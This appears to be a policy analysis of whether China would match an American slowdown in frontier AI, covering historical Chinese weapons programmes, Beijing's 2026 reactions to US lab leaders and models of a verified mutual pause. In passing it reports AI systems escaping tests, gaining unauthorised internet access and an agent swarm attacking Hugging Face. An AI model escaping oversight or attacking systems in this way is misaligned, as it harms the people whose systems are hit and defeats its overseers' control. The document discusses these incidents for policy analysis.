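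After successfully testing the basic design of a neutron bomb in December 1984, China held no nuclear tests for 30 months. The pause overlapped with a Soviet moratorium, but Zhang, the bomb's main supporter, also retired in that period. Scientists then warned the leadership that Washington and Moscow might soon agree to ban testing, so the government paid for faster work. China tested a finished neutron bomb on 29 September 1988. It hurried again in the 1990s, also because it expected a limit.

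By then China had little use for a neutron bomb. Relations with Moscow had improved, and Liu Huaqiu, who had worked on the tests, argued in print that the bomb was expensive, unsuited to the empty Soviet border and contrary to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Liu still wanted China to master the technology as a "technology reserve". Ray finds no evidence that China ever deployed the bomb, and uses Liu's phrase for a general model in which China, in some fields, develops a weapon to match another country's but puts off deploying it, keeping the option to do so later. Ray doesn't apply the model to China's first atomic and hydrogen bombs, which it built and deployed as fast as it could.

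Ray concludes that American decisions did not affect China's final decision. But he also says that a taboo against the neutron bomb had formed as America and France backed away from it, and that China earned credit by not deploying its own. According to Liu's *China and the Neutron Bomb* (1988), the United States had stockpiled neutron bombs but promised not to deploy them overseas, France had tested one without deciding whether to produce it, and the Soviet Union said it had never started production. Other countries' restraint may have influenced whether China deployed the bomb, though it had no visible effect on whether China developed one.

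That distinction is a problem for an AI slowdown. One neutron bomb in a laboratory safe is much less dangerous than a thousand on missiles, but much of the danger of frontier AI comes from development itself, because a model could escape during testing or help build a stronger one before anyone released it. A Chinese lab that built such a model and kept it in reserve would obey a ban on its use but still defeat the purpose of a slowdown. A model held in reserve would also be quicker to use. China would have needed plutonium and tritium to make more neutron bombs, but a lab can copy a finished model onto any suitable chips it has.

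### Missile defence, abandoned and revived

China ended its early missile defence project for its own reasons. Mao ordered the research after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The accounts collected in *China and Ballistic Missile Defense* (Roberts, 2003) disagree about when it stopped. In one, the project ran until about 1977 and cost around $100 million. In another, Deng cancelled it in 1983 after it had achieved little. Other histories put the end in 1980.

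American decisions explain none of these dates well. In 1967 the United States announced a missile defence aimed at China. It accepted strict limits on such systems in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and closed its only site in 1976. China's research continued after both. If the 1983 date is right, Deng gave it up in the same year that Reagan began Star Wars. Roberts found very little evidence that either superpower's defences had driven the Chinese work.

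The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that favours missile defence, concludes from the treaty's thirty years that American restraint never led opponents to stop building up offensive missiles, and that American missile defences never started an arms race. The Chinese cases support the claim about restraint. The claim about arms races needs qualifying, because Star Wars did lead China to start a large research programme, though not to race to build the same weapon.

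Missile defence also shows that research held in reserve can become a weapon. Under the 863 programme, Chinese scientists studied the American technology again, and China tested interceptors in 2010 and 2013. Li Bin thought at the time that the tests were for learning and that China had not decided whether to deploy. But Shu writes in *China's Missile Defense Capability* that China ran three more tests by 2021, and that the Pentagon linked the last two to interceptors already in service.

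### What the cases predict for AI

An American slowdown would come too late to stop China from starting an AI programme, and these cases suggest it would be unlikely to end one. Chinese programmes stopped when they ran out of money, proved too difficult or lost their supporters. Chinese AI has powerful supporters and many customers, so a shortage of chips is the most likely of these obstacles to hold it back.

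The Chinese government's existing plans would probably continue on schedule. Beijing has set AI adoption targets for 2027 and 2030, and it kept to similar dates in its space programme regardless of what the Americans were doing. But a slowdown would remove some of the shocks that have led Chinese leaders to add new programmes. If American labs released nothing startling for a year, officials who wanted a larger AI budget would have no recent American breakthrough to cite in support.

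China did not clearly speed up in any of these cases because the Americans had stopped, either. That is some evidence against the fear that Beijing would rush to exploit a pause, but it is weaker than it looks, because in 1978 and 2010 China was too far behind in crewed spaceflight to take the lead within a few years, however hard it tried. In AI it is months behind, so its leaders might be more tempted to try to overtake the United States during a pause.

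If Beijing decided to exploit a pause, it might be slow to organise. The government took three and a half years to approve money for 863 after Reagan's speech, and sixteen months to publish an AI plan after Lee Sedol lost. At that speed, a six-month American pause would be over before a new state programme began. But the long debates over 863 and spaceflight took place under leaders who had to bargain with one another. Mao ordered a satellite only seven months after Sputnik, although China took another twelve years to launch one. Xi Jinping's control of the Party is closer to Mao's, and today's companies already have the engineers and data centres that Mao's scientists lacked.

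Eight programmes are also a small sample, and some of them overlap. Crewed spaceflight grew out of 863, and Chen Fangyun contributed to both 863 and BeiDou, so these three are not independent examples. The available records are biased too, and the files that might settle the question remain secret. Ray warns that the Chinese memoirs of the neutron bomb appeared after an American congressional report had accused China of stealing warhead designs, so the memoirists had reason to stress self-reliance. Officials seeking money for 863 or BeiDou had the opposite incentive, to present them as responses to a foreign threat.

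The biggest difference from AI is that the state ran most of these programmes and was their only important customer. It could spend about three years choosing between a capsule and a shuttle without losing business to anyone. Moonshot can't wait that long to release a model, because Alibaba and DeepSeek would take its users. The rush after ChatGPT is the only case here that companies led, and a foreign advance changed its pace within months. An American slowdown could ease the pressure from abroad just as quickly, but not the pressure from domestic rivals.

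## China's reaction when American labs called for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026 the heads of leading American labs called for slower AI development, and two of the labs briefly held back some of their work. China's reaction is the closest thing so far to a direct test of how it would respond to a Western slowdown, since bombs, satellites and spacecraft offer only indirect evidence about AI.

| 2026 | In the United States | In China |
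|---|---|---|
| June and July | Lab leaders and employees say safety may require slower development | Some press coverage, no official statement |
| 12–14 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown and tighter chip controls; Trump rejects a slowdown | The *Global Times* and the foreign ministry attack the essay |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Xi visits Washington and agrees to an AI dialogue, but not to a slowdown |
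| 19 November | A rule restricting Chinese use of chips abroad takes effect | Xi meets Trump in Shenzhen |
| 30 November–2 December | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next model | Government advisers in Hong Kong argue against a general slowdown |

### A quiet summer

In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slower development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that mainstream Chinese media covered some of these statements, but the government did not comment and no major policy debate followed.

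Chinese readers could find an accurate account of what the labs had in mind. Analysts at Fudan University explained that Anthropic was describing a simultaneous, verified pause by well-funded labs in several countries. It did not favour a pause by one lab, because competitors would overtake that lab and nobody would be safer. The analysts inferred that both the United States and China would have to join. They also described Anthropic's "AI safety narrative" as long-term positioning, so doubts about the company's motives were in print before September.

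Sheehan suggests why the summer's warnings made so little impression in China. In interviews collected in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he says Americans fit every safety incident into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders look at new evidence without assuming that AGI is near.

Beijing's official silence is hard to interpret. It neither attacked nor welcomed the summer's calls for a slowdown, and it did not ask what a slowdown would involve.

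### One essay, two requests

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He was worried by the acceleration of AI research and by the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well, but he did not ask labs to stop training.

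In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling, distillation and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. These requests were part of the plan, because he thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, and a longer lead would give them more time. In its earlier policy paper, Anthropic had hoped that tighter controls could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" and thought this would also help it engage Chinese experts on safety.

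By the catch-up formula used earlier, a 24-month lead would let American labs work at half of China's pace for four years before China drew level. Amodei would see those years as time for safety research, while a Chinese official would see a foreign government keeping China in second place for four more years.

### "Fearmongering"

The next day, the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). When a reporter asked about the essay on Monday 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. In the quoted reply, he did not say whether China would slow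 down.

According to Sheehan and Zhuang, the *Global Times* and *China Daily* later argued that Amodei would first hold Chinese companies back with export controls, then use the resulting lead to build a global safety regime, so China would have no real part in writing the rules. The newspapers also accused American companies and security officials of smearing China to justify export controls, runaway spending and regulations that shut out American competitors. *China Daily* criticised Americans for treating AI as an "existential, winner-take-all contest". If China's leaders agree, they have less reason to exploit an American pause than Bessent assumes. But *China Daily* is written for foreigners, so its editorial is poor evidence of what the leaders believe.

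Researchers interviewed by the *Global Times* were more specific. According to Stan, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while admitting he would need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation.

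Two days later the newspaper went further, quoting experts who said that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were trying to contain China (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Experts who believe this will see containment in whatever Washington does, so their views are a poor guide to which proposals Beijing might accept.

Reports conflict about what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan, citing the *Global Times*, reports that the ministry called the essay proof that the United States seeks technological hegemony. ABC News reports that the ministry was responding to the FBI and two other American agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation a few days before the essay. The ministry called that accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly on AI. It may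 have commented on both the essay and the accusation. If it commented only on distillation, fewer parts of the Chinese government attacked the slowdown proposal than first appeared.

### The slowdown or the chip controls?

Sheehan and Zhuang find that Chinese officials and state media said little about slowing down itself and directed most of their criticism at how Amodei and other Americans talk about China. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will always respond to the attack.

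The contrast between summer and September supports them, but other things had also changed. The essay was more prominent than anything the labs had said before. It came just after the distillation charge and less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, when both governments had reason to look firm.

The Chinese response to an earlier essay by Amodei complicates the explanation. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, was also hostile to the Party, and Amodei was already well known for supporting chip controls. AI Frontiers reports that AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese social network WeChat, still summarised his warnings faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant". A technology account does not have to defend the Party as a foreign ministry does, but AI Era's response shows that some Chinese readers can take Amodei's warnings about AI seriously despite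 what he writes about their government.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation would look like in practice if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to compute.

### Washington said no as well

Beijing never had to decide how to answer an American offer, because President Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, the day before China's foreign ministry commented. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that he later called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Before Xi arrived, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi's public calls for human control neither confirm nor contradict Trump's account of China's position. The two leaders agreed to no slowdown, and Trump said afterwards that he still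 meant to outpace China.

*‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked Chinese labs in September to help pace frontier AI development. But as one member of Congress, he could not promise them that American labs would slow down too.

Washington then adopted the half of Amodei's plan aimed at China. The 19 November rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, as he had asked, while no American law yet limits how fast American labs develop AI. There is no sign that his essay caused the rule, but the outcome matched the *Global Times*'s warning. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei praised the new incident channel with China and repeated that the United States should not loosen export controls.

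### Scepticism without rejection

In their 19 November study, Sheehan and Zhuang compared the official statements with editorials in state newspapers, coverage in China's technology and business media, and their own conversations with people who work on AI policy there. The business press was mostly factual, tracking what each American executive had said about pacing and describing the rival camps.

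Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that much of China's technical and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it on geopolitical grounds. Many sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, while others doubted that the plan could work. In conversation, some influential members of the policy community said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and were interested in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang add that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

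Chinese advisers who doubt the proposal might still be persuaded. One who distrusts Anthropic might listen to the same idea from a government or a group of scientists, and one who thinks a slowdown is unworkable might reconsider if engineers found a reliable way to verify it. Many Americans have the same two doubts. Better terms would not persuade someone who opposed any limit because they thought China had to win.

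The private conversations are the study's most important evidence and the hardest to check, because Sheehan and Zhuang do not name the people they spoke to. Chinese experts who talk to a Washington think tank are probably more open to cooperation than most, but they had less need to repeat the official line in private. These experts may influence policy, but the Politburo Standing Committee would decide whether to slow Chinese labs.

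### "Development is paramount"

Some of China's best-known AI advisers spoke publicly at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold it back over any single worry. Gong Ke, who had already dismissed the "grand narrative" of AGI, said evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace.

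*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) both describe the forum, but they rely on the same *South China Morning Post* article, so neither confirms the other. The word "leaders" in Kanchwala's title is too strong for a panel of scientists and advisers.

Gao rejected a general slowdown but would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Such systems are close to what worries Amodei, who wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so Gao might accept a narrower rule. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and wanted to require companies to report incidents.

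Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model was about to cross the limits they had set for it. This is a reason to doubt that labs could stop in time, but also a reason to approach those limits slowly.

The panel did not dispute that AI had begun to help build newer AI systems. The speakers also thought China and the United States could cooperate on safety, and Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report. Xinhua covered the forum's opening speeches on governance and cooperation but did not mention the argument over a slowdown.

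### What Chinese executives said

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made his remark about Chinese labs speeding up at a press conference in Shanghai less than a week after Amodei's first essay. He said American labs have so much compute that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may perceive risks Chinese developers can't. Going faster, he said, would let Chinese developers feel those risks too. Stan notes that the *New York Post* reported Xu as saying Chinese labs must speed up. In Reuters' version, he hedged with "I think maybe" and added that China had to "strike a balance" between developing AI and managing its risks.

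Xu thought China was behind and should catch up, and he might have thought so even if no American had mentioned slowing down. He was not proposing to take advantage of an American pause. Huawei also sells AI chips to Chinese labs and would profit if they trained more models. Still, his premise has independent support. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told *The Wall Street Journal* that people in American labs may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. But Chinese labs have had some warnings, such as Kimi K3's escape from its British test a month before Xu spoke.

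If Xu is right, Chinese labs would first speed up and begin to worry only once their models behaved as alarmingly as American ones had. If American labs were six months ahead, that would happen about six months after they became alarmed themselves. An American pause would not delay it unless Chinese labs also slowed down.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, does not appear to have commented on the slowdown. In a transcript leaked in July, he calls "restraint" the company's core strategy, but he was talking to investors about money in May, before the summer's calls for a slowdown, so the remark is not evidence that he supports one. 李 and 温 (2026), who confirmed the transcript with an investor, report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* that Liang said AI was too big for one company to keep all the profits. DeepSeek therefore gives its models away and prices its service to recover the cost of its equipment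 in ten months, although it could charge more. He thought this restraint would raise DeepSeek's chance of building AGI. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) likewise describes him as pursuing an ultimate goal rather than short-term gains.

Liang described progress in AI as a staircase. Last year's step was models that reason at length, and this year's is agents. Next come models that keep learning, then a "singularity" at which a model can develop its own next version, and after that robots. Amodei wants labs to be most careful at the stage where models build their successors. Liang placed that stage two steps ahead but did not suggest slowing down before it.

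Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economic think tank, thinks Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. He told Thompson that they expect American labs to solve the hard problems of alignment (making AI do what people intend) and security, and hope to build on that work. Such a lab might welcome American companies spending more time on safety, especially if they published the results, but would see little reason to do the same.

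### Twelve days and six weeks

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. It described the pause in a document published in November, and Chinese labs may not have known about it while it was happening.

Nothing suggests that Chinese labs changed their plans. According to Zhang, DeepSeek had released V4.1-Flash by 13 September, so it must have finished the model before Amodei's essay appeared. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, three weeks after OpenAI's pause ended. The CAC went on completing filings at about its usual rate. But the releases and filings would look much the same if Beijing had decided in September to speed up or slow down, because training takes weeks or months and most models released that autumn resulted from earlier decisions.

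Moonshot's decision to reduce that model's hacking abilities was the clearest act of restraint. But it did not slow the company's research, and Moonshot has not linked it to the American appeals.

A pause this short also gave China almost nothing to exploit. If OpenAI had been six months ahead of its Chinese rivals, a twelve-day pause would have shortened that lead by about 7 percent. The overall American lead would have shrunk by less, because Anthropic and Google carried on. The Chinese government could hardly have organised a response in that time.

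Anthropic postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model from November to January. It wanted to protect its model weights better, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems, Faisal reports. Other research continues, so the delay barely slows the company's progress. Better-protected weights would also be harder for Chinese spies to steal, so Beijing has no particular reason to see the delay as a concession. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its internal work too, "at a real competitive cost".

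### How much this tests

In 2026 Beijing was reacting to a private American company's proposal, which the US government had rejected and which included measures against China. Its reaction didn't test whether China would reciprocate an American slowdown, because none of the conditions for a real test were met. The slowdown would have to last long enough to matter, cover all the leading American labs and have the US government's support. China would also have to be able to respond without accepting new restrictions on its own industry.

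The angry reply should therefore do little to change anyone's view of what China would do in other circumstances. Suppose an observer had thought there was a 30 percent chance that Beijing would match a serious American slowdown. Suppose also that a government willing to match one had an 80 percent chance of denouncing the essay anyway, and an unwilling government had a 90 percent chance. With these invented figures, the denunciation lowers the observer's estimate only to about 28 percent.

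The episode is better evidence about narrower questions. It shows that Beijing will not treat American lab leaders' safety concerns as a reason to accept tighter chip controls. It also suggests that their calls for a slowdown would not be enough on their own to slow Chinese companies, since none is known to have announced a slower pace in response.

Anthropic's delay lasts until January, so any effect on Chinese labs is still to come and will be hard to identify. If Zhipu's GLM-5.5 slips into 2027, for example, that might look like a Chinese lab matching Anthropic's restraint, but Zhipu was already behind schedule when Anthropic announced its delay.

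## Terms on which China might slow as well

An American government that wanted a mutual slowdown could take a first step alone and invite China to follow, pressure China until it agreed, or negotiate limits that both sides could check.

### A first step that invites another

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for enemies who don't trust each other to reduce their weapons. One side announces a small concession, makes it on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing in return, and invites the other side to respond. If the other side makes a concession too, the first side follows with a larger one. If the other side tries to take advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to restore the balance. Osgood called this "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. The early concessions have to be small enough that a country can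 safely make them and get nothing back.

The clearest success came in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts. The two countries signed no treaty on these cuts and sent no inspectors. But the Cold War was ending, and neither army had much use left for these weapons. Outsiders also could never confirm that Russia kept all its promises.

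OpenAI described its twelve-day pause in 2026 only after it was over, and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay that year as a step towards American legislation, not as an offer to China. A president following Osgood would instead announce months ahead that no American lab would train a frontier model between, say, April and June, let observers confirm it, and promise a longer halt if Chinese labs joined in. China might not respond quickly, since it took almost four years to follow America's halt to nuclear testing. If America led in AI by six months, it could make one such halt without a Chinese response and still be ahead, but a second might use up the lead.

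Smaller concessions would give China more time to respond. The Center for American Progress suggests that American labs publish some of their research on controlling AI even if Chinese labs don't, because safer Chinese models would benefit everyone. But China could publish its own research in return without slowing down at all, so such an exchange would be little evidence of whether it would accept a limit.

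Tit-for-tat is a simpler rule: cooperate at first, then copy whatever the other side did last. It did better than more elaborate strategies in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It works when the players meet many times, can see each other's moves, and can recover from a single betrayal. In AI, the other side might not recover from a betrayal that produced a system that could improve itself. Mistakes are also dangerous. If Washington mistook a new data centre for a secret training run and retaliated, Beijing would retaliate in turn, and the cycle could continue.

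The two governments sometimes match each other's concessions. In 2025 they rapidly escalated their trade and technology restrictions and then negotiated to roll them back, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). But Washington did not punish Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls or sanctions, because it feared upsetting the truce. That is a bad sign for tit-for-tat, which requires each side to respond to violations.

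### Can export controls buy a deal?

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If both countries slowed equally, as in the last row of the catch-up table given earlier, China would never catch up, so an equal slowdown would favor the United States. They conclude that Washington should be ready to restrict trade in AI inputs, such as chips, to get China to accept a mutual slowdown. In 2025 they recommended collaboration over racing, and they still want a deal, but they now expect that getting one will require a threat.

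The threat would work only if China wanted what America could withhold, and China is buying few of the American chips it is already allowed to import. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that the CAC has repeatedly told companies not to buy from Nvidia. Chinese labs want American chips more than their government does, and Moonshot, for example, relies on chips it rents abroad. But the rule of 19 November already restricts those rentals, so Washington can't use the restriction as a new threat. It could threaten to enforce the rule more strictly, which Rhodium Group estimates would double America's compute advantage in 2027, or offer to lift the rule.

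Beijing would also have to believe that it could get relief from chip export controls only by slowing down. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). By December it had approved sales of a better chip, the H200. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably expect to get the next concession for money, without agreeing to a slowdown.

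China can also retaliate. It controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earths, minerals that many advanced products need, and it restricted exports of them in 2025. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* adds that Intel, Broadcom and Qualcomm have each earned more in China than in the United States, so a trade fight would hurt American companies too. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) thinks the rare earth controls "spooked" Washington into its truce.

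*Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a 2026 column in Townhall, argues that the 2024 AI talks in Geneva produced nothing because Washington had no leverage, and that it has some now. The columnist had met Party advisers and the directors of Chinese AI labs, and found that many officials understood that an AI threat from a Chinese company would endanger Beijing too. These officials also complained about export controls.

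Amodei would not trade away export controls for China's cooperation. He wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which protect the lead that, in his view, makes a slowdown feasible. China's only reward for cooperating would then be a lower risk of disaster, while the policy it resents most stayed in place. That may be enough if Chinese leaders come to fear such a disaster. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects geopolitics and could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

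Thorbecke's advice to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest fits Amodei's plan better than Goldstein and Salib's. In practice the two are hard to separate, because chips are both the main object of the trade dispute and the main limit on how fast China's AI can advance.

Washington might offer China something other than chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which China threatens war unless it can confirm that American AI is advancing slowly. The resulting agreement might give China the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Chinese hospitals and factories could use such models, but Beijing wants to be free of American technology, and Washington could withdraw access at any time.

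### Why an agreement has a clock

Even if both governments agreed to stop, each would worry that the other was secretly carrying on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such an agreement could last.

In the model, one country is six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning closes about a tenth of the gap each month. At the start, learning from the leader accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up instead of six, because it has less to learn as it gets closer.

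A leader that only slows down keeps its lead for good if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If it moves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader finishes the race first. Gan puts the follower's own research at 13 percent of the leader's full speed, so the leader needs to devote only about 0.9 percent of its compute to making models more capable. By this estimate, Larsen and Dean's 15 percent cap looks very safe. But Gan inferred the follower's dependence on the leader from the AI Futures Project's guess that China would need about a year to catch up, and didn't measure it. If Chinese labs kept pace through their own research alone, the leader would need to use at least 25 percent of its compute by the same formula, and a leader at 15 percent could lose its lead.

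Some limits on the leader could make the world less safe. In Gan's model, the total risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If only the leader must do its research with older AI systems, the total risk rises to 87 percent, although the leader's own labs become safer. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a rule of this kind, but the 87 percent figure depends on the length of the delay.

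In a mutual pause, both countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but the later the follower cheats, the more chips it has to close the gap. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret programme would then need twelve months to catch up if it began on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The leader would have that long to discover the programme and respond, so its time to act shrinks as the pause goes on.

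Each country has to decide whether to cheat and how much monitoring to pay for. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 points from a mutual pause, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1 from an open race. It also gets 1 point if monitors discover its cheating in time. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent.

If monitors find a secret programme at a rate of m per month and have w months to find it, their chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 percent, m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m points, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383 × 27/1.5, or 6.9 months. Monitors have less time than this once the pause has lasted 18.9 months.

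If monitoring cost half as much, the monitors would need only 3.4 months, and the countries could sustain cooperation through month 31.8. The model doesn't apply after that, because Gan assumes a 36-month pause and a programme begun later would not catch up before the pause ended. This limit doesn't mean that the agreement would collapse. If monitoring cost twice as much, the monitors would need 13.8 months but have only twelve even on the first day, so the countries would never agree to pause.

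### What drives the numbers

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
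| The follower gets 41 percent of its early progress from the leader, not 81 | 2.5 |
| The countries start level, and a twelve-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries start level, and a six-month lead would be decisive | Never possible |

Gan chose the points and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and says there is no evidence on how much governments value survival and control, so the 31.8 months is not a forecast. The more useful finding is that moderate changes in the cost of monitoring can determine whether a pause is possible.

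Governments may be less willing to tolerate undetected secret programmes than the example assumes. Just enough monitoring to deter cheating would still fail to detect 68 percent of them in time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start, by Gan's formula, and neither country would pay for that even at half the cost.

Deterrence also depends on a believable threat to start racing again. Gan's example uses milder risks than the rest of the model, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered cheating would do better to keep waiting, so the threat would not deter cheating. About six months of safety research would lower the risk enough to make the threat believable. Cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

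The example may be too gloomy, because it treats being overtaken during the pause as a defeat. A leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because the leader's research is so much faster. If all that mattered was who built such AI first, the follower would gain nothing by cheating. The leader would also stop running out of time if both countries agreed to add no more chips, though companies that need chips to serve their customers would object.

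In the model, the terms China would like conflict with the terms that would last. If Goldstein and Salib are right, China might insist on catching up before it stops, but a pause between equals is harder to sustain. If Washington gave China chips in exchange for pausing, China would depend less on American research and could catch up faster in secret. Such a deal would need cheaper monitoring or a shorter pause than a deal that kept China behind.

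### What inspectors could and could not see

The AI Futures Project has drafted a plan in which each country declares its chips, inspectors count them, and labs train models only in data centres that inspectors have audited. Advanced chips are a good thing to count because few factories can make them. But China would have to declare the chips its companies had smuggled, or it would be breaking the agreement from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that America has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, so in its scenario most of the monitoring takes place in America. An American president who wanted inspectors in Chinese data centres would have to explain why there were many more of them in American ones.

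Nobody can tell from outside a data centre what its chips are doing, so inspectors would need records from the machines themselves. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether a model was writing software for a customer or helping to design its successor.

Evaluators embedded in the labs could see more. Amodei wants them to have access like an employee's and calls this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Leicht and Singer say evaluators could examine internal models, logs, processes and communications, among other things. They might notice an unannounced model or a team that had moved to a secret project. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but those supervisors work for the same country as the bank. Washington would not trust Chinese evaluators at DeepSeek, and Beijing would suspect American ones of spying. Either government might also use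 its evaluators to help steal a model. Gan's monitoring costs don't include this risk, so the real cost could be well above the level at which his example fails.

Inspectors could not reliably find a better training method, which a researcher can work out with few chips, or a stolen model, which fits on a handful of disks. An agreement could limit how fast either side used these on a large scale, but it could not stop either side from accumulating them during the pause.

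Governments may therefore have to choose limits that inspectors can check instead of those that would do the most for safety. Inspectors could verify a cap on the number of chips without reading any research. A ban on using the newest models to build better ones would address the danger more directly, but checking it would require access to logs and staff. Leicht points out that the American industry hasn't yet agreed whether to define a slower pace by what models can do or by how labs use their compute. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent".

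*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would deal with distrust by supporting each country's own efforts to gather information, as well as any joint ones. The United States and China would be the first members of a small executive council. This would avoid waiting for 193 governments to agree, though it would give China's friends at the UN little say.

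### Small steps and where they have led

The Center for American Progress proposed five outcomes for the September AI dialogue: an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, a working group on pacing, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The governments have since agreed on an incident channel and further talks, but have not announced a definition or a working group on pacing.

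In a social media post in late August, China's state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for talks. The United States should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and it should prove, including through outside audits, that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, since it already restricts its own models more than Chinese ones, and Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028. The Center also refers to a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. A broadcaster's post doesn't commit the government, but these terms are more specific than China's usual demand for an end to technology blockades, and would require much smaller concessions from Washington.

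American officials could also brief their Chinese counterparts on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and answer their questions. Helen Toner of CSET, quoted by the Center for American Progress, calls honesty about such incidents "a huge way to influence China". If Chinese leaders would slow down only after seeing the danger for themselves, a briefing might persuade them before a Chinese model does something similar.

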